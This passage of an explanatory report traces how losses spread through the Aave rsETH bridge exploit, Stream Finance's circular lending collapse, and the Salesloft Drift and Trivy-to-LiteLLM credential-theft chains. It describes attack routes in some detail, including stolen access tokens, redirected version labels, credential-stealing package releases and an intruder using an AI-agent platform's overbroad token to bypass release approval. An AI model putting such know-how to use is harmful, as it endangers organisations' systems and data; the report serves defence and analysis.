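Aave normally raises borrowing rates when a pool runs short, to encourage repayment and attract new deposits, but this time it lowered them. On 19 April it cut the annual borrowing rate for fully lent-out pools on Arbitrum, Base, Mantle and Linea from between 8.5% and 10.5% to 3%. It did the same in the main Ethereum market the next morning. Aave said this kept rates sustainable. Many borrowers had pledged staked ether to borrow more ether, and their health factors were about 1.03, where anything below 1 allows liquidation. A high rate would have pushed them closer to that threshold. But the cut also gave borrowers less reason to repay, and trapped depositors needed those repayments to withdraw their money. One forum user had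 asked Aave to raise the rate.

At about 02:00 UTC on 20 April, Aave also froze wrapped ether on six markets to stop new loans against it. Aave wanted to keep the shortage from spreading to stablecoins and other pools. Depositors in these markets could now neither withdraw their ether nor borrow against it. One depositor on Linea, who had earned about 1% a year and never borrowed, complained of being harmed by other people's decision to accept rsETH.

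An empty pool also makes liquidation harder. Liquidators want collateral they can sell, but when the pool is empty they can receive only Aave's deposit tokens, which they cannot yet exchange for ether. Fewer liquidators will accept those tokens, so a fall in the price of ether could have created bad debt unrelated to rsETH. Aave estimated that a 20% fall would leave less than $300,000 of such debt across the five networks, and a 50% fall about $111 million.

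### A reserve fund with a narrow remit

Aave has a reserve called Umbrella for covering bad debt. Its members lock up deposits in return for extra income and agree that Aave may use them to cover losses. On 20 April the wrapped-ether part of the reserve held about $54 million. It covered only the main Ethereum market, so it could have paid for more than half of that market's $91.8 million loss in the first scenario. In the second scenario, where the total loss was much larger, it would have paid nothing.

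The fund was also shrinking. Members can leave after a 20-day wait, and about 80% of the fund's wrapped ether was already in that waiting period. Aave's risk managers recommended pausing the fund so that members couldn't leave before Kelp made its decision. But the pause would also have switched off the automatic payout, so Aave's token holders would have had to approve any payment.

Several members objected, quoting a promise in Aave's documentation that the fund would work without governance decisions. One pointed out that if Aave used the fund, members would want higher pay to join again, and if it didn't, depositors would doubt that the fund was insurance at all.

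### What Aave had accepted

Aave said that its contracts, price feeds and liquidations all worked as designed, and nothing published about the theft contradicts this. But Aave's rules let borrowers take out more than 90% of the value of their rsETH in loans. Aave also accepted large deposits of rsETH. One forum commenter put the cap at 530,000 rsETH, which would be 84% of the original supply.

TokenLogic (2026), in *[ARFC] rsETH Incident Funding Update*, later asked token holders to help pay for the damage. Robby Greenfield, commenting on the proposal, wanted reforms first. He argued that loans against bridged rsETH should have been limited to 50% of its value because the bridge relied on a single verifier, and that Aave should require a full list of the contracts, oracles and bridges behind each token before accepting it. Another commenter compared demanding reforms first to making a drowning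 child admit his mistake before pulling him out.

A 50% borrowing limit would have fully protected Aave only if Kelp had spread the loss widely. In that case, rsETH would have fallen 15.12%, and $100 of it would still have covered a $50 loan. Otherwise, it would have fallen 73.54%, reducing the collateral to about $26 and leaving the lender about $24 short. Only a cap on the number of copies Aave accepted would have contained that loss.

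### The dispute over one signature

In an account published the day after the theft, LayerZero blamed Kelp for relying on one verifier and said it had recommended several. It said its protocol had "functioned exactly as intended" and that there was "zero contagion" to other applications. No other application on LayerZero received a forged message, but the depositors stuck at Aave were evidence that the failure had spread beyond LayerZero's network.

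Kelp replied on 20 April that a single verifier was the setting in LayerZero's documentation and the default for new tokens of this kind, according to The Block's *Kelp DAO shifts blame to LayerZero for $292 million exploit* (2026). Kelp also said that the two companies had discussed the setting when Kelp expanded to other networks, and that LayerZero had confirmed it was appropriate.

Kelp then pointed to an analysis of about 2,665 active contracts built on LayerZero, 47% of which used a single verifier. That figure is hard to reconcile with LayerZero's account of one customer ignoring clear advice, but it doesn't prove that LayerZero approved Kelp's setting. A company can recommend one arrangement in its checklist while its sample settings lead customers to another.

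On 8 May LayerZero apologized. The Block's *LayerZero issues public apology for Kelp DAO exploit response* (2026) reports that the company still thought developers should choose their own security settings, but admitted it had been wrong to let its verifier act alone for high-value transactions. The company had not kept track of what the verifier was protecting.

In its full report ten days later, LayerZero said that Kelp's bridge had once required two verifiers and later switched to one, according to The Defiant's *LayerZero's Incident Report Says Kelp Downgraded From 2-of-2 to 1-of-1 DVN*. If so, that helps LayerZero's case, because Kelp did not simply leave a default in place. Kelp maintains that LayerZero approved the configuration. Either way, LayerZero ran the verifier that signed the false message and the servers that gave it false data, and Kelp allowed that one signature to release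 everything in the escrow.

LayerZero no longer lets its verifier be the only one required on any route. The company said in May that it was changing its default settings to five verifiers where possible and never fewer than three. It also replaced the cloud systems that the attacker had entered and reused none of the old credentials. The protocol still accepts any verifier settings an application chooses, so an application could rely on a single verifier run by another company. Kelp moved its bridge to Chainlink's competing system, and Solv Protocol said it would do the same with more than $700 million of tokenized bitcoin.

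### Who paid

Neither of Aave's scenarios happened, because outsiders agreed to refill the escrow. A coalition called DeFi United, led by Aave Labs and Kelp, set out to back every rsETH again. Once the copies were fully backed, Kelp would have no loss to allocate, and ordinary loans against rsETH would be sound.

TokenLogic, a firm that works for Aave's token holders, set out the figures on 24 April. It subtracted the 43,168 ether for the rsETH that Kelp had secured from the copies' full value of 163,183 ether, leaving 120,015. The ether frozen on Arbitrum would provide 30,766. Closing the thief's loans would bring in up to 12,323 from Aave and 1,845 from Compound, another lender, because at full value the collateral was worth more than the debts. That left a shortfall of 75,081 ether.

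TokenLogic proposed that Aave's treasury give 25,000 ether, about 15% of the original shortfall. Companies and individuals had already pledged 14,570 ether, and Mantle had offered to lend up to 30,000. Whale Alert reports that Mantle's loan could run for up to 36 months and that Aave would secure it with 5% of its revenue and about $11 million of its own tokens. LayerZero gave 5,000 ether, about 3% of the original shortfall, and lent Aave another 5,000. One forum commenter thought it unfair that Aave should bear so much of the cost while the companies that had caused the problem paid so little.

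Nobody could liquidate the thief's loans at first, because Aave's contracts still used the rsETH price from before the theft, which kept the loans' health factors just above one. The Block's *Aave liquidates Kelp DAO attacker's remaining rsETH positions* (2026) reports that on 6 May, with approval from its governance, Aave changed the price its contracts used so that the loans fell into deficit, then seized the collateral for the recovery. The same power over prices would be dangerous if an attacker gained it.

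By 9 May the coalition had raised more than $300 million. DL News reports that it planned to restore the backing without imposing any loss on users. The Block's *Kelp DAO, Aave to resume rsETH operations* (2026) reports that the coalition had destroyed the thief's rsETH on Arbitrum and would refill the escrow in stages. Aave later let users borrow against wrapped ether again in all six markets, according to The Defiant's *Aave Restores WETH LTV Ratios Across Multiple Networks*. Under the coalition's plan, depositors and owners of rsETH recover their full claims, and the cost falls on donors, Aave's treasury and Aave's future revenue.

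The ether that Arbitrum froze is still subject to a competing claim. On 1 May, lawyers for people with unpaid terrorism judgments against North Korea and Iran served a notice to block its release. They argued that if North Korean hackers had stolen the ether, it was North Korean property and could go towards those judgments. The Defiant's *Court Greenlights Arbitrum DAO Vote to Move $71M in Recovered Kelp ETH* reports that a judge let the transfer to Aave go ahead without deciding whether the creditors can claim the money. If they can, the coalition will have up to 30,766 ether less than it planned for and will need longer to repay its loans.

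## How Stream Finance's loss spread through tokens used as collateral

A token can also fail as collateral because its issuer loses money. On 4 November 2025, Stream Finance, an investment project that issued tokens in return for deposits, announced that an "external fund manager" had lost about $93 million of its assets. Within a day its main token, xUSD, fell from $1.26 to as little as $0.16. Several lenders that had accepted xUSD as collateral lost money, although nobody had broken into their systems.

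### Who managed the money

Stream's customers deposited stablecoins, ether or bitcoin and received tokens in exchange. Those who deposited USDC got xUSD, whose price rose above a dollar as returns built up. Omelchenko reports in *How Stream Finance's Collapse Exposed DeFi's Looping Yield Bubble* that Stream advertised 18% a year on USDC when Aave paid 4.8%. Stream called itself a "tokenized market neutral fund", meaning its profits were not supposed to depend on whether prices rose or fell. It disclosed little about how it made those profits.

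Most of what is known about the managers comes from a lawsuit that Stream Trading Corp., the company behind the original project, filed on 8 December 2025. DL News' *Stream Finance founders sue business partner* sets out the allegations. The founders closed the first version of Stream in November 2024 and handed control to a trader, Caleb McMeans, in January 2025. McMeans let another trader, Ryan DeMattia, invest more than $90 million off the blockchain, and on 2 November DeMattia admitted that he had lost nearly all of it. In the complaint, Stream Trading Corp. concedes that the precise facts are unclear but alleges that DeMattia used Stream's assets to cover a personal loan after crypto prices crashed on 10 October.

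These claims come from one side of a lawsuit. The Defiant's *Stream Files Lawsuit Against Operator ‘0xlaw’ Over $93 Million Loss* quotes an earlier post by Stream's operator, whom the complaint identifies as McMeans. He wrote that none of his own strategies had lost money and that he planned to sue the manager responsible. If the complaint's date is right, Stream was short of money for more than three weeks while lenders kept treating xUSD as sound collateral.

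The complaint puts the $93 million loss at about 17.5% of the assets McMeans managed, which implies a total of about $531 million. Inabinet's *Bankrupt Yield Fund 'Stream Finance' Commences Liquidation Process* puts the loss at roughly half of user deposits. That fits The Defiant's *Stream Finance Starts Collecting Creditor Claims in Step Toward 'Global Resolution'*, which reports about $160 million in frozen deposits. The loss is 58% of that amount.

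The larger total probably includes borrowed money. According to Tiger Research's *Collapse of the Defi Jenga*, an online commentator called CBB warned on 29 October that xUSD had only $170 million of collateral on the blockchain but $530 million of borrowing. Stream owed its lenders the full amount even if its investments lost money, so a 17.5% loss on everything it managed could destroy more than half of its customers' deposits.

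### Tokens that backed each other

Stream borrowed much of this money against its own token. It pledged xUSD to a lender, borrowed stablecoins and used them to create more xUSD, which it could pledge again. Tiger Research compares this to getting a bank loan with an IOU you wrote yourself.

A second company, Elixir, made the loop longer. Elixir issued deUSD, a token meant to be worth one dollar, and lent USDC to Stream. On 28 October, a week before the collapse, Schlag, as the head of the investment project Yearn is known, published an analysis of the two companies' transactions. Omelchenko reports that Schlag found Elixir lending through a private vault on Morpho, where Stream was the only borrower and xUSD was the collateral. Schlag also traced one batch of USDC from a Stream wallet. Stream moved it through several addresses, swapped it for USDT, used the USDT to create deUSD, and then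 used borrowed assets to create more xUSD. By Schlag's count, $1.9 million of USDC ended up supporting about 14.5 million xUSD.

At $1.26 each, those tokens had a face value of about $18.3 million, or 9.6 times the original money. A loop reaches that multiple if each round reuses about 90% of the money from the round before:

1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10

Each round also creates a debt, so the loop can run without losing money as long as lenders trust the tokens. But the same few dollars support all the claims, and only the first people to withdraw can get them. Schlag estimated that the whole system had less than $0.10 of real collateral for each dollar, though he said it was hard to be sure.

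By the end, the two companies' tokens depended heavily on each other. On 6 November, Elixir (2025) wrote that Stream held roughly 90% of all deUSD, Elixir's token, worth about $75 million, and that a loan to Stream made up a similar share of deUSD's remaining backing. If Stream could not repay the loan, deUSD would lose most of its backing. Stream's deUSD would then be worth less, leaving Stream even less able to repay.

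Elixir had said on 3 November that it alone had the right to redeem xUSD from Stream at $1, but this right was worth little once Stream ran out of money. Elixir paid out 80% of the deUSD holders other than Stream, then stopped redemptions so that Stream could not cash in its deUSD before repaying the loan. The price of deUSD fell from about $1 to under three cents within hours. Cancelling the two companies' debts against each other may have been fair between them, but it seems to have left other lenders with collateral that nobody would redeem. Stream appeared to have pledged deUSD for loans elsewhere, according to *Stream Finance (XUSD) Situation and Impact Assessment* by Entropy, a firm that works for Arbitrum's token holders.

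### A run, and prices that did not move

The run on Stream started with the Balancer theft of 3 November, which did not involve Stream. Nervous investors began withdrawing from any pool that looked connected. Many xUSD holders, already worried by the posts about circular lending, asked for their money back. Stream froze withdrawals when it announced the loss.

Liquidation is meant to limit lenders' losses when collateral loses value. But in at least one large Morpho market, the oracle kept reporting $1.26 for xUSD while its market price collapsed, so the loans looked safe and the contract did not allow liquidation. Tiger Research explains that some projects update prices by hand so that a brief dip does not trigger needless liquidations.

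Even if interest eventually makes such a loan eligible for liquidation, nobody has a reason to liquidate it. Suppose the contract offers liquidators a 5% bonus. A liquidator who repays $100 of debt receives about 83 xUSD tokens, which the contract values at $105. At a market price of $0.16, those tokens are worth about $13. Morpho's documentation page *Bad debt* warns that this problem arises whenever the oracle's price exceeds the market price by more than the bonus.

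An accurate price would have stopped new loans against xUSD at its old value and let liquidators start earlier. It would probably not have saved every lender, because xUSD fell faster than liquidators could have sold large amounts of it.

Compound had a similar problem with sdeUSD, an interest-earning version of deUSD that it accepted as collateral. Omelchenko reports in *Compound Resumes Withdrawals from USDC, USDS Markets* that sdeUSD fell to $0.86 while Compound's oracle still showed $1.06. That made the trade used against Venus profitable for anyone allowed to borrow more than 81% of the collateral's stated value (0.86 / 1.06), and Tiger Research says some traders exploited the gap.

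Compound's risk manager, Gauntlet, recommended an emergency pause. Compound stopped new loans and withdrawals in three stablecoin markets but still let people repay loans and add collateral. It reopened withdrawals in two of the markets the next day. The pause came before deUSD's final collapse, so it probably prevented a much larger loss, but depositors couldn't withdraw their money for a day or more.

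The lender Yei Finance was one more step away from Stream. It had accepted as collateral a staked version of fastUSD, a token backed by deUSD. When fastUSD failed, Yei had about $8.6 million of loans against it, which its team promised to repay.

### Separate markets and the people who chose them

In Aave's shared pools, one bad type of collateral can hurt depositors who never used it, as rsETH did in 2026. Morpho, Euler and Silo instead let people set up separate markets, each with its own collateral and lenders. Many depositors put their money into a vault, and a manager called a curator divides it among these markets.

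A deposit can pass through several services without the depositor knowing what it is exposed to. JohnnyTime, who founded the security firm Ginger Security, had put family savings into what he understood to be a safe USDC vault. In *Contagion Fears Loom as Stream Finance Discloses $93 Million Loss*, Squiffs quotes his account that the money went from the investment service Beefy to a Silo market on Arbitrum, run by the curator Varlamore, and then into xUSD. He said nobody had told him.

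Silo's lenders on Arbitrum had about $15 million of bad debt by Entropy's early count, about $14 million of it in Varlamore's vault. Morpho had about $700,000 of bad debt there, in a vault run by the curator MEV Capital. Depositors in that vault lost 12%, according to an article republished by the crypto exchange MEXC. Depositors in MEV Capital's vault on Ethereum lost about 3.5%, mostly through sdeUSD. Threshold Network's *Elixir deUSD Morpho Vault Incident Postmortem November 2025* (2025) dates the Ethereum write-off to 12 November, more than a week after Stream's announcement.

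Morpho's co-founder Paul Frambot argued that the separation had worked, saying in comments republished by MEXC that more than 319 other vaults had "zero exposure". Chorus One's *DeFi Curators in 2025* also found that only one of about 320 vaults had lent directly against xUSD. But these counts appear to leave out the private vault through which Elixir had lent Stream roughly $68 million, nearly a hundred times the $700,000 loss. They also cover only xUSD, so a vault that had lent against deUSD could be counted as unexposed and still lose money.

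Separate markets also did not stop people from withdrawing. Chorus One describes depositors in sound vaults all trying to withdraw at once and finding too little cash available, because a vault cannot draw on cash in markets it has not lent to. Squiffs reports that deposits at Morpho and Euler each fell by between $400 million and $600 million in a day. These depositors mostly faced delays rather than losses.

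Euler's results were the most mixed. *Euler Q1 and a Retrospective*, published by Euler's developer, Euler Labs, says that the markets run by Euler's token holders had no direct exposure to Stream's tokens. The company calls this partly luck. Euler's main risk adviser had supported accepting tokens linked to Elixir, and Euler nearly did so before another adviser objected. But on the Plasma blockchain, outside incentives had attracted large deposits, and Stream borrowed much of the money and defaulted a few weeks later. Euler Labs says the default "effectively wiped out" Euler's second-largest deployment. Separate markets gave little protection there because many of them had lent to the same borrower.

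Aave had no direct losses from Stream on Arbitrum, although it uses shared pools. The choice of collateral therefore mattered at least as much as the separation of markets. According to *Behind the Scenes*, published by another lender, Inverse Finance, its risk team paused new borrowing against a deUSD-linked token in May 2025, months before Stream's loss, citing Elixir's operations and the changing risk of deUSD. Inverse Finance's token holders voted in August to drop the deUSD-linked token altogether.

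Some lenders have since recovered money. Inabinet reports in *Elixir Launches USDC Recovery Portal for Lenders Impacted by Stream Insolvency* that Elixir offered about 80% to people who had lent against its tokens on Euler and Morpho, if they gave up all legal claims. Stream took longer, and its liquidators announced plans to distribute what was left after about six months of silence. They later asked creditors to submit claims.

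### What a map of the loans leaves out

Public blockchains let outsiders trace many of these links. Yields and More, a DeFi research group, found about $285 million in loans against Stream's tokens and said there might be more. Squiffs reports that two creditors, the curator TelosC and Elixir, accounted for $190 million of that total, or two thirds. A lender that had no dealings with Stream could still have faced most of the danger through one of those two.

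Loops make such maps hard to read because the same dollar can appear several times. Stream reported more than $200 million of assets, while its website showed over $382 million of deposits. The data site DefiLlama removed millions from its figure for Stream shortly before the collapse, after analysts complained of double counting. Each extra round of the loop made Stream look bigger, which would have reassured a lender that judged it by size.

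*Institutionalizing risk curation in decentralized credit*, a December 2025 paper on vault managers, names "recursive exposure and dependency loops" as the main risk of vaults that move money among other vaults. It argues that recursive borrowing raises returns in calm periods and speeds up liquidations under stress, as in the lending that preceded the 2008 financial crisis. At Stream, however, the frozen prices held back liquidations, leaving lenders with the losses. The paper also says investors should examine what a vault's contract lets its manager do with collateral, which would have helped people who did not know their vault could buy xUSD.

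A full map of the contracts could have shown who would lose money if xUSD failed, but it would have revealed less about Stream's own investments. The missing $93 million was off the blockchain, where only the managers could see it. DefiLlama's founder, known as 0xngmi, said after the collapse that projects with money on centralised exchanges, which keep private records, were "a black box in terms of verification". He was considering asking them to share their data.

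Entropy ran into the same limit when another dollar token, USDX, lost its peg days after xUSD did. Silo had about $12.2 million of potential exposure to USDX, but Entropy could not tell whether USDX's issuer had dealings with Stream. Blockchains also record who holds a stablecoin but not which banks hold the cash behind it. *Tracing Stablecoin Contagion during the USDC Depeg* (2026) examines a case from March 2023, when the stablecoin USDC briefly lost its peg because part of its cash reserves was at Silicon Valley Bank, which had just failed.

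## Stolen credentials at Salesloft Drift and LiteLLM

A thief who steals a credential from one company can use it to get into another, and may find more credentials there. In August 2025, thieves took access tokens from Salesloft, which makes sales software, and used them to copy data from its customers' Salesforce accounts. In March 2026, an attacker who had broken into a security scanner's build system published malicious releases of several other programs. One was LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to many AI models. Agent frameworks and MCP servers often install it.

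### Drift's access to Salesforce

Drift is Salesloft's AI chat agent for sales enquiries. Many companies connected it to Salesforce, where they keep records of clients, deals and support requests. Each company approved the connection once, and Drift then held an access token for the company's Salesforce data, which it used whenever it needed a record.

In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) of Google attribute the thefts to a group they call UNC6395 and date them from 8 August to at least 18 August. In CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*, co-author Tyler McLellan explained that a single token stolen from Salesloft had given the group access to the stored tokens of every organisation linked to Drift. Austin Larsen told CyberScoop that Google knew of "over 700 potentially impacted organizations".

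The tokens worked without a password or second factor, so neither protected these customers. Drift also held refresh tokens, which can be exchanged for new access tokens when the old ones expire, so the thieves could have kept their access until someone revoked the refresh tokens.

The thefts were also hard to spot, since the requests came from an application that the customer had approved. *Unpacking the Salesloft Incident* (Foulger, 2026) describes two American customers of the security firm Darktrace. At one, on 17 August, an account logged in through Drift from an unfamiliar address while its user was active elsewhere. At the other, a day later, the intruder logged in, queried the support records, apparently requested a bulk export and deleted a job record, all within a minute. Darktrace's software suggested disabling the user, but the customer had set it to wait for a person's approval,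 which would probably have come too late even if it had been prompt.

Salesloft first warned of malicious activity on 19 August. The next day it worked with Salesforce to cancel all of Drift's Salesforce tokens, and Google said the attacks then stopped. The two companies could close every connection at once, so customers did not have to find the intruder in their own systems before access was cut off.

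But the damage was wider than Salesloft first reported. Salesloft had said that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the thieves had also taken tokens for Drift Email and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google cancelled those tokens only after this discovery, more than a week after the Salesforce tokens were cancelled. The Drift Email tokens gave access only to mailboxes that customers had linked to Drift.

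### Passwords in the copied records

Larsen and colleagues think the thieves mainly wanted more credentials. After copying the Salesforce records, the thieves searched them for passwords, keys to Amazon's cloud service and tokens for Snowflake, a service that stores companies' data. A customer asking a supplier for technical help may paste a password into the request, leaving it in the supplier's Salesforce account as plain text.

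Cancelling Drift's tokens did not make those passwords safe, so Google told Drift's customers to search their records for credentials and replace any they found. A company that had never used Drift could also be at risk if it had sent a key to a supplier that did.

It is unclear how often the thieves used the stolen credentials to get into further systems. In late August 2025, Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, had seen no such use in its investigations. Foulger writes that logs later contained unusual changes to access keys, which suggested that the intruders were trying to keep long-term control of accounts. This is some evidence that they went further, but it does not show how many companies were affected. Salesforce spoke of only a "small number of customers". Google's figure of 700 is the number of organisations that needed to investigate.

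### Trivy's incomplete repair

Trivy is an open-source scanner that checks software for known security flaws. Thousands of projects run it in their build systems, which automatically test code and publish new releases. Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* points out that a scanner needs broad access to whatever it scans, often including the settings that hold a project's credentials.

In late February 2026, an attacker exploited a configuration mistake in Trivy's build system and stole a privileged access token. Aqua Security, the company behind Trivy, disclosed the break-in on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but it did not cancel all the old ones at the same time. According to an advisory in the vulnerability database GCVE, the replacement took a few days, during which the attacker could have used a still-valid token to copy the new credentials.

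Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) reports that the attacker returned on 19 March and, at about 17:43 UTC, redirected 76 of the 77 version labels for a Trivy add-on to malicious code. The add-on runs the scanner in GitHub's build service, and projects that had used the same labelled version for years now received the malicious code. The attacker also published a malicious version of Trivy itself, 0.69.4. Both copied credentials from the systems they ran on. The scan still ran and produced its usual results, so developers had little reason to suspect anything.

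Aqua says it contained the attack at about 20:38 UTC, but by its own figures version 0.69.4 remained available until 21:42, a total of about three hours and 20 minutes, and the add-on was unsafe until 05:40 the next morning, almost 12 hours after the attack began. Projects were protected if they had pinned the add-on to an exact piece of code by its digital fingerprint, but not if they had pinned it to a version label, because anyone with enough authority over the add-on's project could move the label.

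Aqua's commercial products were not affected, because the company builds them in a separate system and adopts changes from the open-source version only after a delay and a security review. On 22 March the attacker got back in, published two more malicious versions of the open-source project and made some of Aqua's internal code public.

### Five days from Trivy to LiteLLM

Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) links the Trivy releases to a series of further thefts by a group called TeamPCP. Trend Micro traces the same campaign.

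| Date in March 2026 | What the attacker took over | How the attacker got in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | Trivy and its add-ons | Credentials that survived the 1 March clean-up |
| 20–22 | More than 40 packages on npm, a registry for JavaScript code | Publishing tokens stolen from infected systems |
| 23 | Add-ons and editor extensions from the security firm Checkmarx | Stolen Checkmarx credentials |
| 24 | LiteLLM | Publishing credentials, probably stolen through Trivy |
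| 27 | Telnyx, a library for phone services | A publishing token, also linked to Trivy |

In the npm attack, a malicious program automatically took publishing tokens from the systems it reached and used them to release infected versions of the packages those tokens gave access to. Trend Micro reports that the program infected 28 packages from one publisher in less than a minute.

LiteLLM was an especially useful target because it gives programs a common way to call more than 100 AI models, so a machine that runs it may hold keys for several AI companies as well as for cloud services. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, lists three weaknesses in the company's build system. All its steps, including the security scan and publishing releases, shared one environment. The publishing credentials were long-lived and available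 throughout that environment. The system also installed Trivy without fixing a version. LiteLLM currently believes that a malicious copy of Trivy ran during a scan and took the credentials.

Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* found that the build job that ran Trivy had access to more than 230 secrets, including cloud keys and the credentials for publishing LiteLLM. However, in all the logs Boost sampled from 19 to 24 March, that job had installed a clean version of Trivy, 0.69.3. The malicious version may have run in another job or on a developer's computer instead. Trivy is still the most likely source of the compromise, given the timing of the attacks and the tools they shared, but Boost could not establish the exact route.

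On 24 March the attacker uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 (10:39 UTC) and 1.82.8 (10:52 UTC) directly to PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. Both stole credentials from the machines they ran on. Version 1.82.7 did so only if a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway component, while 1.82.8 did so whenever Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM.

A bug in the attacker's code exposed the theft by making machines run out of memory. Callum McMahon of the research company FutureSearch noticed the problem while testing an MCP plugin for Cursor, an AI coding tool. The plugin had installed the malicious release of LiteLLM as a dependency, so he received it without choosing to use LiteLLM. Trend Micro thinks the theft could have gone unnoticed for days or weeks without the bug.

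A public warning appeared on LiteLLM's GitHub page at 11:48 UTC. The attacker, who by then controlled the chief executive's GitHub account, closed the warning an hour later. Boost counted 334 comments under it, of which 293 were generic remarks such as thanks for a helpful answer. These remarks came from 123 accounts, many of them old and seemingly owned by real developers. Boost suspects that the attacker had stolen those developers' logins too. If so, the attacker was using earlier victims' credentials to keep new victims from learning what had happened.

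### How long, and how many downloads

Accounts differ widely on how long the malicious releases were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says about 40 minutes, and FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* says 46, with PyPI blocking the releases at 11:25 UTC. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives two hours and 32 minutes, which would put the block at about 13:11. PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI did the blocking, the first public warning came 23 minutes after FutureSearch's time for the block, and Boost found the releases still available when the attacker closed the warning at 12:49.

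The time matters because downloads accumulated quickly. FutureSearch counted 46,996 in its 46 minutes, about 69% of them of the more dangerous 1.82.8. PyPI counted more than 119,000 over the full period. That works out as

119,000 / 152 minutes ≈ 783 downloads per minute

PyPI estimates that people and automated systems normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times per minute, so roughly 46% of installations received a malicious version. PyPI infers that these systems had not pinned LiteLLM to a specific version and took the newest release each time. FutureSearch also found that 2,054 of the 2,337 PyPI packages that depended directly on LiteLLM, or 88%, allowed one of the malicious versions. LiteLLM's official container image (a ready-to-run copy of the software and its dependencies) was unaffected because its makers had pinned those dependencies.

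The 119,000 downloads are a poor estimate of the number of victims. A build system may download a package many times a day, and some copies of 1.82.7 never ran the harmful part. But one download onto a shared build system could expose a whole company's credentials.

### Mercor and the August reports

Mercor, a startup that recruits experts to help train AI models, was the first organisation to confirm publicly that it was a victim of the LiteLLM attack, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center. It told Fortune (2026) that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. Mercor can confirm its own breach, but its statement is weak evidence that thousands of other companies were affected.

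The extortion group Lapsus$ said it took about four terabytes from Mercor, including source code, a user database, recorded interviews and identity documents. SANS mentions reports that the thieves used a stolen credential for the company's private network. Mercor's customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and Fortune said claims that the thieves had obtained some customers' datasets were unconfirmed. Meta stopped working with Mercor, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026). A customer could therefore be affected through Mercor without having installed LiteLLM.

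Much larger numbers appeared in August 2026. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) took the figure in its headline from CloudSEK, a security firm that had studied files the attackers collected. SC Media also reported over 430,000 affected "CI/CD pipelines", the automated processes that build and publish software, but that number seems to be a count of files. The CyberSec Guru's blog article *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* reports that CloudSEK analysed about 434,000 files and that another firm, Hudson Rock, analysed an archive of 433,909. Hudson Rock identified 118,829 of the files in its archive as data from build systems and linked them to 2,488 corporate domains.

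The two firms' totals agree closely, probably because both firms examined the same archive, so neither total independently confirms the other. The files are good evidence that the attackers obtained data from many organisations, but they do not show that the attackers used it to enter those organisations' systems. CloudSEK says its own figures need independent verification.

LiteLLM may not be the source of most of the data. Corgea (2026) cites a third firm, SOCRadar, which believes that many of the named organisations lost their credentials earlier, through Trivy. That is plausible, because Trivy's malicious add-on was available for much longer and ran in build systems by design. If so, the figure of 2,500 is an estimate for the whole campaign, of which LiteLLM was one part.

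Some organisations knew they might be at risk but never reported a theft. The Apache Software Foundation's *Trivy Security Incident* (2026), posted the day after the Trivy attack, says that a small number of the foundation's projects used the add-on. Those projects are potential victims, as are the companies named in the August archive. Mercor is different because it confirmed a breach.

Removing the malicious packages did not cancel the credentials stolen through them. An access key copied in March 2026 could still work in August if its owner had not replaced it. The FBI warned about this in July, four months after PyPI blocked the releases, according to The CyberSec Guru.

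### A second malicious LiteLLM release

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) explains that on 27 May somebody at LiteLLM accidentally put a master key in a public code repository. Staff noticed, removed the file and listed the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it.

On 10 October an intruder used the key to enter LiteLLM's platform for running AI agents. The platform was an experiment in having agents propose changes to code, and it held a GitHub token for that purpose. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, and the company had not restricted it to the few permissions the agents needed. GitHub did not require a second factor to use it. The intruder had the owner's authority over every repository and used it to take two engineers' tokens.

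LiteLLM normally required an authorized engineer to start a release and a special account, tied to a device in its office, to approve it. That week it had relaxed the rule to publish fixes faster, letting any two engineers start and approve a release. The intruder started the release with one stolen identity and approved it with another. Jensen and Wang say the owner's token would have let the intruder remove the normal rule anyway, though with more risk of being noticed.

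The malicious version, 1.107.0, appeared at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October. LiteLLM learned of it shortly before 13:00, and it was no longer available on PyPI by 13:23. The container images stayed available until 14:20 because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them.

In March the attacker bypassed LiteLLM's build pipeline, and the official container image remained safe. LiteLLM then divided its build system into separate parts and began signing its container images so that users could check where they came from. In October the attacker used the pipeline, which LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges "built, signed and published" the malicious release. Users who checked the signature would have confirmed that the release came from LiteLLM. Neither the signature nor the requirement for two people could help once one intruder held several people's credentials.

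### One supplier and a chain

The Drift thefts spread from Salesloft to its customers, not from one customer to another. Salesloft knew which customers had connected Drift, so it could notify them and help cancel their tokens centrally. No single company could do this for the campaign that began with Trivy. Each victim had to find out what it had lost and replace its own credentials, and PyPI's download counts do not show who needs to be warned.

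Whether such a chain grows depends on how many new victims each victim leads to. Suppose 1,000 projects run a malicious release before its removal, 5% of them lose a credential that can publish another package, and 10% of those credentials still work when the attacker tries them:

1,000 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 5

If every new victim also leads to five others, there are 155 after three rounds (5 + 25 + 125). If owners cancel credentials quickly enough that only 1% still work, each victim leads to half a victim on average, and the expected total is only one, however long the chain continues:

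0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1

The numbers are invented, and real packages differ enormously in how many projects use them. An attacker can also choose the most valuable credentials first. But the calculation shows why replacing credentials slowly or only partially, as Aqua did in March, can matter so much. Faster removal, build systems that isolate publishing credentials from other programs, and credentials that expire quickly each reduce the spread by lowering one of the three factors.

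The two patterns can combine. The passwords in the Drift data could have led to a chain of further thefts, and LiteLLM was one link in a chain but also reached many users directly.

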